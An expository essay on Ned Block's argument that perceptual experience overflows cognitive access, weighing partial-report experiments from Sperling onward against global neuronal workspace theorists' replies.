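# Ned Block's overflow argument against the global neuronal workspace theory of consciousness

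## What does Block distinguish, and what does the workspace theory explain?

In his overflow argument, Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, claims that people experience more at a single moment than they can reason about or report at that moment. He argues against the global neuronal workspace theory, one of the leading scientific theories of consciousness. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed its predecessor in the 1980s, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache turned it into a theory about the brain. On their view, information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many cognitive systems at once. Block accepts that broadcasting explains how information becomes available for thought and speech, but he denies that it explains what it is like to have an experience. His main evidence comes from experiments in which people glimpse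 an array of letters or shapes, say they saw nearly all of it, and can report only about four items.

The dispute rests on a distinction that Block drew in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). He thought that the word "consciousness" covers several different things, and that people often draw conclusions about one of them from premises that are true of another. He compared them to some seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence who used a single term for heat and temperature. When the experimenters compared two heat sources, one came out hotter if they tested whether each could melt paraffin, and the other if they measured how much ice each melted in a given time.

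### Experience and access

Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block concedes that he cannot define the notion without circularity, so he gives examples instead. The clear ones are seeing, hearing, smelling, tasting and being in pain, and he adds thoughts, desires and emotions. More contentiously, he also assumes that the properties that make up experience are distinct from any cognitive or functional property, meaning anything one could specify by describing thought or writing a computer program.

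Access consciousness concerns what a person is in a position to do with a content. On Block's 1995 definition, a state is access-conscious if, in virtue of one's being in it, a representation of its content is "poised" for three uses:

1. as a premise from which to reason,
2. in guiding action rationally, and
3. in guiding, just as rationally, what one says.

Meeting all three conditions is enough, but Block does not require the speech condition, because he wants chimpanzees and other animals without language to qualify. In people, speech is still the best practical guide.

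Block chose "poised", meaning ready and waiting, over "accessible" to exclude dormant beliefs. Many people learned at school that the sun is 93 million miles away but have not thought of it for years. They could retrieve that belief, so it is accessible, but it is not on the verge of use. If accessibility were the standard, every dormant belief would count as access-conscious without being experienced, and the two kinds of consciousness would be separate merely because of how Block had defined them. The definition also includes "rational" to exclude the guesses that people make in blindsight, the central example in the 1995 paper.

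### The blindsight argument

Damage to the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins its processing of signals from the eyes, can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. If an experimenter flashes something there and asks what the patient saw, the patient says "nothing". Some of these patients can nevertheless guess reliably, when pressed, where the stimulus was, which way it moved, or whether a grid was horizontal or vertical. Some can shape a hand correctly to grasp an object that they say they cannot see. They do not use any of this unprompted. In an example from the psychologist Anthony Marcel, a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. (Block allows the example some poetic licence, since these patients probably perceive shapes too poorly to pick out a glass.)

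Several philosophers and psychologists drew a conclusion from this about what consciousness is for. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The patient is not conscious of the glass.
2. The patient does not use information about the glass in reasoning, in reports or in spontaneous action.
3. So the function of consciousness is to make information usable in these ways.

Block objects that the first premise does not specify which kind of consciousness is missing. If we take the patient's word, the patient has no experience of the glass, but also no access to it. The lack of access alone explains the patient's behaviour, because people cannot plan with information that never reaches the systems they use for planning. The case therefore does not show what experience does. The argument commits a fallacy by crediting experience with an obvious function of the machinery of access.

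Experience may still have the function in question, since blindsight is compatible with several explanations. The patient may lack access because the experience is missing, which Block calls a bold hypothesis and not a fallacy. The experience may instead be missing because access is, both may be missing because of a common cause, or experience and access may be the same thing.

In *Consciousness without conflation*, Atkinson and Davies (1995) thought Block was too hard on the psychologists. Block defines access as a disposition, and it is natural to look for an underlying property that grounds a disposition. People ordinarily say that they can report a pain because they feel it. A psychologist who holds this everyday view can infer from blindsight that experience has a role, without confusing experience with access. Block replied that whether a content is accessible depends on which pathways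 happen to be open in the whole system, so the intrinsic character of experience may play no part in the explanation. The two sides hardly differ on the logic, since Atkinson and Davies agree that the joint absence of experience and access does not by itself show which depends on which. But they doubt, with some reason, that many psychologists had really committed the fallacy.

Their criticism also led Block to change his definition. "Poised" describes a disposition, which is a readiness for something to happen, whereas an experience is happening now, so the two are awkward to compare. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, a revised version of the paper, Block replaced "poised" with "broadcast", a term he took from Baars's theory. Since then his notion of access has been very close to the workspace theorists' notion of consciousness.

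### Superblindsight and the drill

To show that the two notions are distinct, Block looks for cases of one without the other. His example of access without experience is an imagined patient with blindsight who has learned to prompt himself, so that he no longer needs an experimenter to make him guess. When there is an X in his blind field, he just knows it, the way some people just know what time it is. He can reason from this knowledge and act on it, yet he says that it is quite unlike seeing an X in the intact part of his visual field. Block calls this superblindsight. He thinks that no actual patient has it and offers it only as a conceivable case.

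One objection is that the patient's access is too poor for the case to count, and that with access as good as normal sight he would have the experience as well. Block answers that access is also limited in peripheral vision, yet there is plainly an experience. If you wave a coloured object near your ear, you can see it move but make out little of its shape or colour. A sharper objection, from Kobes (1995) in *Access and what it is like*, is that the patient reasons with the thought that there is an X, and this thought is itself an experience. On this view, the underlying perceptual state has its effects only by producing that thought. It is therefore not access-conscious by Block's own standard, which requires a content to be available directly in virtue of the state. Block replied that the perceptual state need not work only through the thought. He can stipulate this, but he describes the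 information as popping into the patient's thoughts, which sounds a good deal like what Kobes proposes.

Block gives an everyday example of experience without access. You are deep in conversation when, at noon, you realise that a pneumatic drill is digging up the street outside and has been for some time. Block says you experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

Kobes suggests that you may instead have grown so used to the noise that you stopped hearing it, and that at noon you realise only that it is loud and has not changed for a while. Block had excluded the hum of a refrigerator as an example for this reason. Or perhaps you had faint access to the sound from the start, as mere noise, and an equally faint experience of it. Other commentators pointed out that people raise their voices over a din they are not attending to, which looks like use of the information.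 Block answered that raising one's voice is not reasoning, and that if such a slight use counted as access, the guesses of blindsight patients would count too, so there would be access without experience. This reply is fair, but it does not answer the suggestion that access was faint rather than absent. Joseph Levine, a philosopher who supported the distinction in his commentary on Block's paper, also thought that only the degree of access changes at noon. In any case, the example depends on what someone concludes at noon about the minutes before, and a listener who had stopped hearing the drill might well conclude the same thing as one who had been hearing it.

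### From local processing to broadcast

According to the workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, each within its own network. Dehaene (2026), in his lectures at the Collège de France, gives face recognition and spatial orientation as examples. The theory holds that none of this local processing is conscious. The summary in *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* states explicitly that this rules out phenomenal consciousness inside the processors.

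*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* presents a version of the theory in which three conditions must hold for something seen to become conscious. First, neurons in the visual cortex must explicitly code the features that the person will see. Second, their activity must be strong and long-lasting enough to reach a second stage of processing, which involves the parietal and prefrontal cortex in particular. Third, the signals travelling forward from the visual areas and the amplification that attention sends back must reinforce each other until the whole assembly "ignites". Neurons across the brain then keep one another active, so the representation sustains itself. According to *Are we ever aware of concepts?*, the change is sudden and comes about 300 milliseconds after the stimulus.

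Ignition lets the workspace broadcast the winning content to the systems for speech, memory, planning and decision. The broadcast travels through the long axons of workspace neurons, the fibres that carry their signals between distant regions. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* describes these axons as especially dense in the prefrontal, parieto-temporal and cingulate cortex. A theory of this kind readily explains blindsight. Processing that stays in a local network can still influence a forced guess, but the patient cannot use it to plan and cannot report it unprompted.

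The capacity of the workspace is small because contents compete for it. Dehaene describes only one coalition of processors sending its output to the workspace at a time. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* explains that the winning coalition inhibits its rivals, so contents pass through one after another. A coalition can carry more than one item, but only a few. Block equates the workspace with working memory, which keeps about four visual items ready for current use. If experience consists in broadcasting, the limit on the workspace should also limit experience, and Block attacks this prediction.

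### Three claims

Block's writings contain three claims that are easy to confuse. The most modest is that the concepts of experience and access differ, so that thinking of a state as an experience is not the same as thinking of it as available for reasoning. A workspace theorist can accept this, because two concepts may refer to the same thing. Kobes takes roughly that position, proposing that experience and access are one phenomenon described in two ways.

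A stronger claim is that a state can have one of the two properties without the other. This does conflict with a workspace theory of experience. *Are we ever aware of concepts?* quotes Dehaene as writing that global availability is "precisely what we subjectively experience as a conscious state". One actual experience whose content the workspace did not broadcast would make that false. So would one actual case of superblindsight, because it would show that broadcasting is not enough for experience. Merely imaginable cases are much weaker evidence, and Block himself allowed in 1995 that experience and access might turn out to be much the same thing empirically. Baars replied that they are the same, because you can report, remember and act on the letter you are looking at but can do none of this with print at the edge of vision. Block answered that such examples show only a correlation, like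 the one between weight and mass at the surface of the Earth.

The remaining claim is that experience and access have different neural bases. Block defends it in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, where "cognitive access" means that a representation is available to reasoning, memory and report. He distinguishes what causes a thing from what makes it up. Bananas could not exist without air and light, but they do not contain them. Similarly, the machinery of cognitive access might be no part of experience even if people never had an experience without access, so the claim could still be true. A workspace theory of experience has to reject the claim because, on that theory, workspace activity is part of what makes up an experience.

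None of this is an objection to the workspace as an account of access. In 1995 Block complained that Baars had promised a theory of private experience, with a toothache among his examples, but supplied a model of access. He did not call the model a bad one, and he later borrowed its central term. Dehaene and Changeux, in a 2004 review that Block quotes, explicitly limited themselves to "conscious access", and Block does not object to a theory with that limit. To refute a workspace theory of experience itself, he needs an actual experience without access, and the drill is weak evidence for one. The 1995 paper contained another candidate, supported by laboratory data, in George Sperling's 1960 experiment with briefly flashed letters. Block later built the overflow argument around that experiment.

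## How do partial-report experiments support the claim that experience overflows access?

Since the 1880s, psychologists had found that people who glimpse an array of letters can name only a few of them, yet insist they saw more. This claim was hard to test because people cannot list letters they have already forgotten. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, borrowed a solution from school examinations. An examiner asks about a few parts of a course, without revealing the questions beforehand, and uses the answers to estimate how much the student knows in total.

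### Sperling's letters

Sperling trained five observers over twelve sessions. His largest arrays had three rows of four symbols, a mixture of consonants and digits, and appeared for 50 milliseconds. When observers tried to write down a whole array, they got 4.3 symbols right on average. With smaller arrays, they scored about the same whether the exposure lasted 15 milliseconds or 500.

In the partial-report test, a tone sounded just as the array vanished. Observers had to report only the top row after a high tone, the middle row after a middle tone and the bottom row after a low tone. They could not know in advance which row they would have to report, so their score on one row was a fair sample of what they had retained of all three. They got about three of the four symbols in a row right. Multiplying by three rows gives an average of 9.1 symbols available, ranging from 8.1 for the weakest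 observer to 11.0 for the best. In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), Block uses a rounder figure of 3.5 letters per row, which gives 10.5 out of 12.

Either figure is far more than four. Suppose the observers had retained only four symbols, scattered at random over the array. Each row is a third of the array, so the row that the tone picked out would contain 4/3, or about 1.3, of them on average. Betting on one row would not have helped, since an observer who memorised the top row would score four a third of the time and zero otherwise, which again averages 1.3. (Some observers did start betting when Sperling delayed the tone, and he changed his instructions to discourage it.)

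The surplus was almost gone when the tone came a second after the array. Observers then got only 38% of the row right, equivalent to about 4.6 symbols across the whole array, hardly more than when they tried to report everything. Psychologists later named this rapidly fading trace iconic memory.

### Eight rectangles and the measure K

Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003), in *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness*, replaced naming with a simpler judgement. Their observers saw eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then a second array in which one rectangle might have turned. A line pointed to one rectangle, and the observer said whether it had changed.

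Capacity depended on when the line appeared. Block puts it at almost 8 rectangles when the line came with the first array, between 6 and 7 when it came during the blank, up to 1.5 seconds after the rectangles had gone, and about 4 when it came with the second array. People therefore kept most of the display for much longer than Sperling's observers had, but lost all but about 4 rectangles as soon as new ones appeared.

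These capacities allow for guessing. An observer who has forgotten a rectangle will still be right about half the time, so researchers use a measure developed by the psychologist Nelson Cowan:

K = N × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

N is the number of items in the display. The hit rate is the proportion of changes that the observer detects, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of trials without a change on which the observer reports one.

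If an observer remembers exactly four of eight rectangles, the line points to one she remembers on half the trials, and she answers correctly. On the other half she guesses, and says "changed" 60% of the time. She therefore detects 80% of the changes, 50% from memory and 30% by luck, and her false-alarm rate is 30%. K is 8 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 4. Guessing adds the same 30 percentage points to both rates, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect. But K is a true count only if people either remember an item or have lost it completely. If they can partly remember an item, K is a score, and we should be careful about reading it as the number of items in the mind.

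### Thirty-two rectangles

Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008), in *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, raised the number of rectangles to as many as 32. Each was horizontal or vertical, and the array appeared for a quarter of a second. When the rectangles were white on black and the cue came 10 milliseconds after they vanished, performance was nearly perfect even for 32. It was significantly worse when they were red on an equally bright grey. Block put the capacity for red on grey at about 17 in 2007 and at 20 in 2011, but Sligte and colleagues plotted it on a graph without stating a number.

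When the cue came one second after the array, capacity was the same for both displays. Zerr, Gayet and colleagues (2021), in *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice*, read it from the graph as about 16 of 32 items. When the cue came after the second array had appeared, capacity fell to roughly the usual four. Sligte and colleagues attribute the extra capacity at one second to a further store, fragile visual short-term memory (fragile memory for short).

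The claim that fragile memory lasts about four seconds comes from a separate experiment with only eight rectangles. According to Block, observers retained 7 of the 8 rectangles after one second, 6 after two and a half seconds and 5 after four, while working memory stayed at 4.

Observers may have remembered a few large patterns instead of many separate rectangles. To prevent this, Sligte and colleagues rotated all the other rectangles between the two arrays, so that anyone who relied on the overall pattern would see a change on every trial. The rotation also made the latest cue less useful and inflated the difference between conditions by about a fifth. But the cue during the blank still roughly doubled capacity when the items were letters, digits or zodiac signs, which are hard to group.

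I would be more cautious about the figure of 16, which corresponds to 75% correct answers on a question where guessing gives 50%. Zerr and colleagues converted the capacities back into percentages and found that a cue during the blank improved accuracy over a later cue by 12, 20, 22 and 15 percentage points for displays of 4, 8, 16 and 32 items. The benefit in accuracy hardly depends on display size, so much of the growth in estimated capacity (K) comes from multiplying a similar benefit by a larger number of items (N).

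### Is the extra capacity only in the eye?

The retina registers far more than four letters at once, but its activity is only an input to the later processing on which experience depends. If an afterimage of the array lingers in the eye, people may read the cued row off it, as they would have read it off the screen. A large capacity of that kind would not be evidence about experience.

The red-grey display tested whether the surplus was an afterimage in the eye. The retina's rods, which work in dim light, keep responding for a while after a stimulus has gone, whereas its cones stop quickly. Rods are colour-blind, so they cannot distinguish red rectangles from an equally bright grey background. With the earliest cue, the white-on-black display had an advantage over the red-grey one, but a flash of light before the cue removed it. With a cue at one second, there was no such advantage and a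 flash had no effect, but a mask of irrelevant rectangles reduced capacity to the level of working memory. The surplus at one second is therefore not an afterimage in the eye.

Block also cites a 1970 experiment in which G. Engel showed each eye a different pattern of random dots. People saw depth only when the brain combined the two patterns. The trace left in one eye's pathway lasted about 80 milliseconds, but the experience of depth lasted about 300. The retina cannot store depth of this kind, because each eye receives only one of the patterns.

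The reply works less well for Sperling's letters, where the cue came almost at once. Sligte and colleagues conclude that iconic memory is mainly a retinal afterimage, although they tested people in a dark room to make afterimages stronger. Block's claim that iconic memory is not based in early vision also now looks too strong. Teeuwen, Wacongne and colleagues (2021), in *A neuronal basis of iconic memory in macaque primary visual cortex*, recorded from the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes while two monkeys remembered briefly flashed line segments. When activity there was still strong after the segment had gone, the monkeys chose correctly 61% and 57% of the time, compared with 52% and 51% when it was weak. This area lies beyond the retina, and later areas may also contribute. But the finding makes it easier to suppose that iconic memory is something experience draws on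 rather than part of it, which gives Block a good reason to rely on fragile memory.

### Is fragile memory a separate store?

Because Block equates working memory with the workspace, the surplus at one second supports his argument only if it lies outside working memory. He therefore relies on further experiments from Sligte and Lamme's group in Amsterdam. In one, Vandenbroucke and colleagues drew attention away from the display in three ways, for example by giving people a demanding second task. Working-memory scores fell substantially, but fragile-memory scores fell only slightly. In another, a magnetic pulse to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area important for working memory, lowered working-memory scores but left fragile memory intact.

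Later work has weakened this case. Botta, Martín-Arévalo and colleagues (2019), in *Does spatial attention modulate sensory memory?*, directed people's attention to one of six places before letters appeared there. Attention affected fragile memory, as well as iconic and working memory. Bradley and Pearson (2012), in *The Sensory Components of High-Capacity Iconic Memory and Visual Working Memory*, found that memory for ten simple items had dropped to chance after about two seconds.

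Zerr and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a cue gives access to a store that can hold 16 items. If it does, well-trained people should remember nearly all of a 12-item display. Ten observers practised for 12 hours each, more than 40,000 trials in total. Within a few hundred trials, the benefit of the cue levelled off at two items, with observers showing a capacity of six with the earlier cue and four with the later one. Zerr and colleagues conclude that there is a single store, working memory, in which people hold some items weakly, and that the cue lets them strengthen one before the next array overwrites it. They concede that this account doesn't explain Sligte's highest figures. Practice doesn't explain them either, because Sligte's observers had practised just as much with the later cue.

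Most recent work on these cues takes the same view. *Color first, space next, orientation last* treats them as a way of directing attention within working memory. Woodman and Polyn (2026), in *Visual memory*, a tutorial review, go straight from iconic memory to working memory. *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?* rejects the idea of successive stores with shrinking capacity altogether. The separate store is therefore still a possibility, but Block cannot treat it as established. If Zerr and colleagues are right, the usual limit of four partly reflects how many items survive the second array, and the surplus in the rectangle experiments may lie inside the workspace.

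### The overflow argument

Set out step by step, the argument is roughly this:

1. Until the cue comes, the visual system holds specific information about nearly all the items, enough to tell one letter from another.
2. People experience that specific content for nearly all the items.
3. The workspace can hold only about four items at once.
4. A person has cognitive access to an item only if it is in the workspace.
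5. So people experience more items than they have cognitive access to.

The partial-report results support premise 1. Premise 3 rests on the whole-report results and on many other studies of working memory. Premise 4 follows from what Block means by cognitive access. The data do not establish premise 2. A correct answer after the cue shows that the information was somewhere in the brain before the cue, but the information may have been unconscious until then, as workspace theorists hold.

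The conclusion is also weaker than the one Block drew from Sperling's experiment in 1995, when he thought it showed experiences that were not accessible at all. People can report any row if the tone picks it out, so every letter is accessible, and by 2007 Block had accepted this objection. He now claims only that most of the items must go unaccessed on any one occasion, because there is not enough capacity for them all. In 2011 he compared this to a lottery, where the fact that not everyone can win does not mean that any particular person could not have won.

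The weaker claim still contradicts a workspace theory of experience, because an item that people experience without accessing is a counterexample even if they could have accessed it. A defender could loosen the theory by counting an item as conscious if attention could bring it into the workspace. Block replies that attention can also bring in items that everyone agrees are unconscious, so the looser standard would count too much as conscious. The weaker claim is also easier to test, because an experimenter can sample unaccessed items one row at a time, while nobody could check a report of an experience that is inaccessible in principle.

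### Did people experience the letters they were not asked about?

Block's main reason for premise 2 is that people say they saw all or nearly all of the letters. Baars notes that they keep saying so even after discovering that they can report only three or four. Participants in a 1926 study said the same without being asked to report particular items, so the impression does not seem to come from noticing how easily they can answer. Block adds that these reports led to a successful prediction, that people who see the whole array should be able to report any row on demand. But the prediction would also have come true if the information had been unconscious, so its success is little evidence about experience. And people who say "I saw all the letters" might mean only that they saw that there were letters everywhere.

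Other evidence concerns what kind of information people retain. Landman and colleagues found that observers who watched rectangles for changes in either size or orientation did no worse than those who watched for changes in size alone, as if they were consulting a picture of each rectangle. Vandenbroucke, Sligte and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Attended Representations are Perceptual Rather than Unconscious in Nature*, used the Kanizsa illusion, in which people see the edges of a shape that is not there. The illusory shapes improved memory for items that attention had not yet selected more than they improved working memory. Vandenbroucke and colleagues infer that people experience the unattended items. I think the result shows only that the visual system had already constructed the shapes, and whether a person can have such a construction without experiencing it is what the two sides dispute.

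Two experiments test people's impressions against their performance, using a five-by-five grid of dots with one empty place. The experimenter divides the 24 dots into two sets of 12 and shows one set after the other. The observer has to find the place that neither set filled, which is easy for anyone who sees the two sets together as one grid. Geoffrey Loftus and colleagues flashed both sets briefly and, in separate trials, asked people to rate how far the sets seemed to form a single grid. The ratings matched success at finding the missing dot almost perfectly. This is good evidence that we can trust what people say about how a brief display looks. But it does not show that they experienced anything they had not accessed, since the task requires them to use the impression they rate.

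James Brockmole and colleagues (2002) left the second set on the screen and had people form a mental image of the first. Memory for the first set dropped sharply when the set vanished, then recovered to about 90% of the dots after a second and a half and stayed near that level for several seconds. Block takes this to show a capacity of about eleven items, far above four.

A pattern of twelve dots may count as fewer than twelve items, though. The dots are identical, so people have to remember only their positions, and they can group neighbouring dots into lines and corners. Four shapes of three dots each would fit into working memory. Block himself points out that Americans can easily remember the nine letters FBICIAIRS because they form three familiar acronyms.

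A rough calculation also makes the number less impressive. There are about 5.2 million ways to place twelve dots in 25 positions, so it takes about 22 yes-or-no questions, or 22 bits, to identify one of them. By Sperling's figures, four random consonants carry 17.6 bits, and the nine or so symbols available to his observers carried about 40. The dot pattern is therefore closer to five letters than to twelve. (Bits are only a rough guide, since people's memory for letters depends more on the number of items than on the information in each.)

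Suppose the dots do count as twelve separate items. This looks like a clear case of cognitive access, because the observers formed the image deliberately, over more than a second, and used it to solve a problem. The experiment would then suggest that people can access about eleven items, and the limit of four in premise 3 would be wrong. Block could answer that only the gap reaches the workspace, because the image merges with the dots on the screen and the missing one stands out, as it would in a printed grid. That is possible, but the scores alone are no better evidence for it than for grouping.

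## Can workspace theorists explain the same results without unaccessed experience?

Workspace theorists accept that the visual system holds details of nearly every letter before the cue. They deny premise 2, that people experience those details. They therefore have to explain why people say they saw all the letters, and have given several explanations.

### The refrigerator light

Dehaene and Naccache replied to Block in 2001 by sorting the information in the brain into three sets. Some of it can never reach the workspace. Some is in contact with the workspace and would enter if the person attended to it. The rest is already in the workspace. In Sperling's experiment, the whole array is in the second set, but only a few letters are in the workspace at any moment. Dehaene and Naccache suggested that Block had mistaken the difference in size between these two sets for a difference between two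 kinds of consciousness.

Block points out that the answer depends on whether people experience everything that attention could bring into the workspace or only what is already there. In the first case, experience overflows the workspace. He takes Dehaene and Naccache to hold the second view, on which the other letters merely seem to be part of experience because people experience each one whenever they attend to it. Block calls this supposed mistake the refrigerator light illusion, because someone might similarly think a refrigerator light is always on if it is on whenever he opens the door.

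The three sets also led Block to clarify his terms. A content is accessible in the narrow sense if it is already in the workspace, where reasoning and report can use it without further processing. It is accessible in the broad sense if it is in the workspace or attention could bring it there. Block claims only that experience exceeds narrow accessibility. The philosopher Jesse Prinz accepts this and ties experience to broad accessibility instead. Schlicht (2012), in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, also interprets the data so that experience remains linked to accessibility. But a workspace theorist who adopts the broad standard gives up the claim that experience consists in broadcasting. Block also objects that the broad standard would count unconscious items as experienced. He cites experiments by Marisa Carrasco in which drawing attention to a faint pattern raised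 its apparent contrast, enough to make an invisible pattern visible.

Block has two main objections to the proposed illusion. First, people can often overcome a mistake in reasoning once they understand it, yet he doubts that Sperling's arrays look any different to Dehaene. Second, people would be wrong about the appearance itself, whereas in an ordinary illusion things are not as they appear. Block calls this a hyper-illusion and knows of no clear case.

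Naccache and Dehaene offer an example from research on reading. A computer tracks the reader's eyes and replaces the text outside a small moving window with strings of X's, yet readers still say they see a normal page. Block answers that the visual system builds up its picture of a page over several glances, so readers may really experience the words they saw a moment ago. This answer works for lines they have already read, but less well for the lines below, which the computer has never shown them in normal form.

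### Change blindness

Dehaene and colleagues added an argument from change blindness in 2006. In change blindness experiments, two photographs that differ in one object alternate, with a blank screen between them. People who say they see the whole scene can miss the difference even after 50 repetitions, although they notice it at once if they are attending to the object. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that people consciously process very little of a scene at a time, and think they see all of it because they know they can attend to any part.

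Block thinks that people see the object that changes but don't compare its two states. To notice a change, they must categorise what they saw in a way that allows comparison with the next picture, and they do this for only a few items. He points out that people can miss the difference while looking straight at it. Daniel Simons and Ronald Rensink, two psychologists who had helped to establish change blindness, conceded in 2005 that it does not show that people's visual representations are sparse. Workspace theorists can accept this, because they already agree that the brain represents a great deal and dispute only how much of it people experience.

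The experiment with eight rectangles supports Block up to a point. Observers missed many changes when the cue came latest, as in any change-blindness experiment, but they did much better when it came during the blank, so the details had still been available. Missing a change therefore doesn't prove that the details were absent. But neither result shows whether people experienced them, and change blindness supports neither side more than the other.

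### Letters in general

Naccache and Dehaene took a milder position in a commentary on Block's 2007 paper. They admitted that "illusion" was not quite the right word, since people can report any letter when asked. They now proposed that people attend to the array in two ways. When people spread their attention over the whole array, only the approximate number of items and the fact that they are letters reach the workspace. When a cue makes them focus on one place, the identity of the letter there reaches it too. On this account, people who say they saw all the letters are right, but they are reporting generic content.

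Some workspace theorists predicted that if an experimenter replaced one letter with another, or even with a digit, before people focused on it, people might not notice and would still say they saw all the letters. This result would not settle the dispute, because Block could say that people might experience the original letter and then its replacement without comparing the two.

Block objects that people should notice a change from generic to specific experience. If they experienced the letters without particular shapes until the cue, they should then see the shapes appear, as when a distant object comes into focus. He has found no reports of this in the literature and cannot detect the change himself. In 2011 he added that it is hard to understand what such a generic experience would be like. Observers would see letters that did not look like any particular letters, or long rectangles that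 looked neither horizontal nor vertical.

The first objection is weak, because Block's own account of change blindness is that people often fail to notice changes in what they experience, and they may miss this one too. The second is stronger for rectangles than for letters. David Papineau, another commentator on the 2007 paper, argues that consciously seeing something means recognising it as something, so a person can recognise an array without recognising the characters in it. A photograph could not show the array without showing the characters, but vision may not work like a photograph. Block agrees with this, and notes that an impressionist can paint a hand without settling how many fingers it has. So he cannot rule out generic experience in general. But it is hard to imagine looking at a long rectangle in plain view for half a second and seeing its shape without its orientation.

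### Fragments and false letters

Sid Kouider, Vincent de Gardelle and Emmanuel Dupoux proposed that people are partially aware of the uncued letters. The visual system processes a word at several levels, from fragments of letters to whole letters to the word itself, and people may have access to a lower level without the higher ones. On this hypothesis, Sperling's observers briefly had access to fragments of every letter. Since they expected letters, they took the fragments for letters, but they could assemble only about four letters before the remaining fragments faded. Kouider and Dupoux had earlier found that a briefly flashed "GENER" affected how people then identified colours, just as "GREEN" did.

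Block welcomed this as a version of his own view. He argued that fragments are specific content, and that if people experience enough of them to tell the 26 letters apart in every row, their experience is rich. But Kouider and colleagues say that people have access to the fragments. If they are right, the workspace holds a little information about many items as well as full information about a few, and experience does not overflow access. The disagreement is then about premise 3, because a workspace limited to four identified letters could still hold fragments of others.

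De Gardelle, Kouider and Jérôme Sackur tested the role of expectation in *Perceptual illusions in brief visual presentations* (2009). They hid a few false letters, such as a rotated or mirror-reversed R, in the rows that people did not have to report. Participants still felt that they had seen only letters. On some trials they also picked out the symbols they thought had been in the array, and they sometimes chose a real R when the array had contained an uncued false one. They reliably recognised false letters in the cued row, and they recognised symbols that looked nothing like letters whether or not the row was cued. In *How rich is consciousness?* (2010), Kouider and colleagues argued more broadly that those who claim evidence for experience without access either count unconscious contents as experience or rely on an impression of richness that comes from illusory contents.

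Block has three objections to the experiment:

- The experimenters lowered the contrast of the display and followed it with a mask, a pattern that interferes with the image. People then recalled only 1.47 of the 4 items in a cued row, or about 4.4 of 12, so hardly any of the surplus over working memory was left to study.
- By the experimenters' own estimate, the illusion accounted for errors on only about 10 to 15 per cent of occasions, which someone who thinks experience is rich but imperfect would expect anyway.
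- Participants picked out the symbols well after the cue, and by then the cue might have erased some of what they had experienced before it.

The first objection is the most serious because the experiment removed most of the effect it was meant to explain. Block notes that a red-on-grey display would have avoided afterimages without removing most of the effect. The results still pose a difficulty for both sides. People distinguished letters from other symbols in the uncued rows, so they had more than a bare impression of "letters". But they could be wrong about which shapes they had seen and feel just as sure, so their confidence is poor evidence that they experienced each shape accurately.

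### Summary impressions and missing colour

Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett (2011) combined two of these ideas. They hold that the letters' identities are stored unconsciously until the cue directs attention to them, and that until then people are conscious of the gist of the array. The gist can include summary information about unattended items. In an experiment by George Alvarez, for example, people tracking four moving discs also knew roughly where the centre of a group of four other discs was. Cohen, Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher developed the idea in 2016, arguing that people see more than the handful of objects in working memory, because they also take in summaries of the rest of the scene, but far less than they think they do.

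Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested how far people overestimate what they see. In virtual-reality headsets, 160 observers explored filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal, with no task. On the last trial, the computer tracked each observer's gaze and removed the colour from the outer part of the view over five seconds. The outer part then stayed black and white for another eight seconds, wherever the observer looked. The size of the region left in colour varied between observers, with 40 observers for each size.

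| Radius of the region with colour | Observers who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

In everyday viewing, a circle with a radius of 10 degrees covers less than 5 per cent of the visual field. Every observer could see that the colour was missing when the experimenters pointed it out afterwards. In a second experiment, 20 observers looked for the loss of colour, and on average they could detect it reliably only if it began within about 37.5 degrees of where they were looking.

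This failure makes general impressions of a colourful visual world hard to trust. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method cannot strictly separate a lack of experience from experience that people forgot or could not access. They favour a lack of experience because it would be surprising if people saw most of the colour vanish and forgot it at once. But this reasoning holds only if the observers' experience changed when the screen did. The visual system may have kept supplying colours from earlier glances, as Block proposed in 2007 to explain colour at the edge of vision. The observers would then have had a rich but inaccurate experience of the scene.

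Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026), in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, argue that overconfidence alone may not explain why the edge of vision seems so detailed. They review evidence that the visual system extends what it samples at the centre into the periphery and infers missing details from past experience. Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, link awareness of colour in the periphery to memory of the scene. If the visual system fills in colour, people may be right about how the periphery looks to them. That would undermine the appeal to illusion, but it would not show that the filled-in colours lie outside the workspace.

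### Could the details have been unconscious?

Naccache and Dehaene's explanation, like Cohen and Dennett's, requires a detailed representation that people do not experience. Block calls this unmotivated because there is no independent evidence for such detailed unconscious iconic memory, and people's own descriptions conflict with it. In the most direct test he knew of, David Soto and colleagues showed people a striped patch, followed by a mask, and asked whether it was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from a clearly visible patch that came two or five seconds later. People who said they had seen nothing were still right slightly more than 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Block argues that such a weak memory for one patch could not explain how observers retain five or more rectangles for up to four seconds.

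Comparing Soto's patches with the rectangles is unfair to the workspace theorists. Dehaene and colleagues (2006) distinguished subliminal stimuli, which are too weak to reach the workspace even with attention, from preconscious ones, which are strong enough but unattended. Soto's masks made the patches very weak, whereas the rectangles were unmasked and in plain view. Poor memory for subliminal patches does not show how much a preconscious representation can hold.

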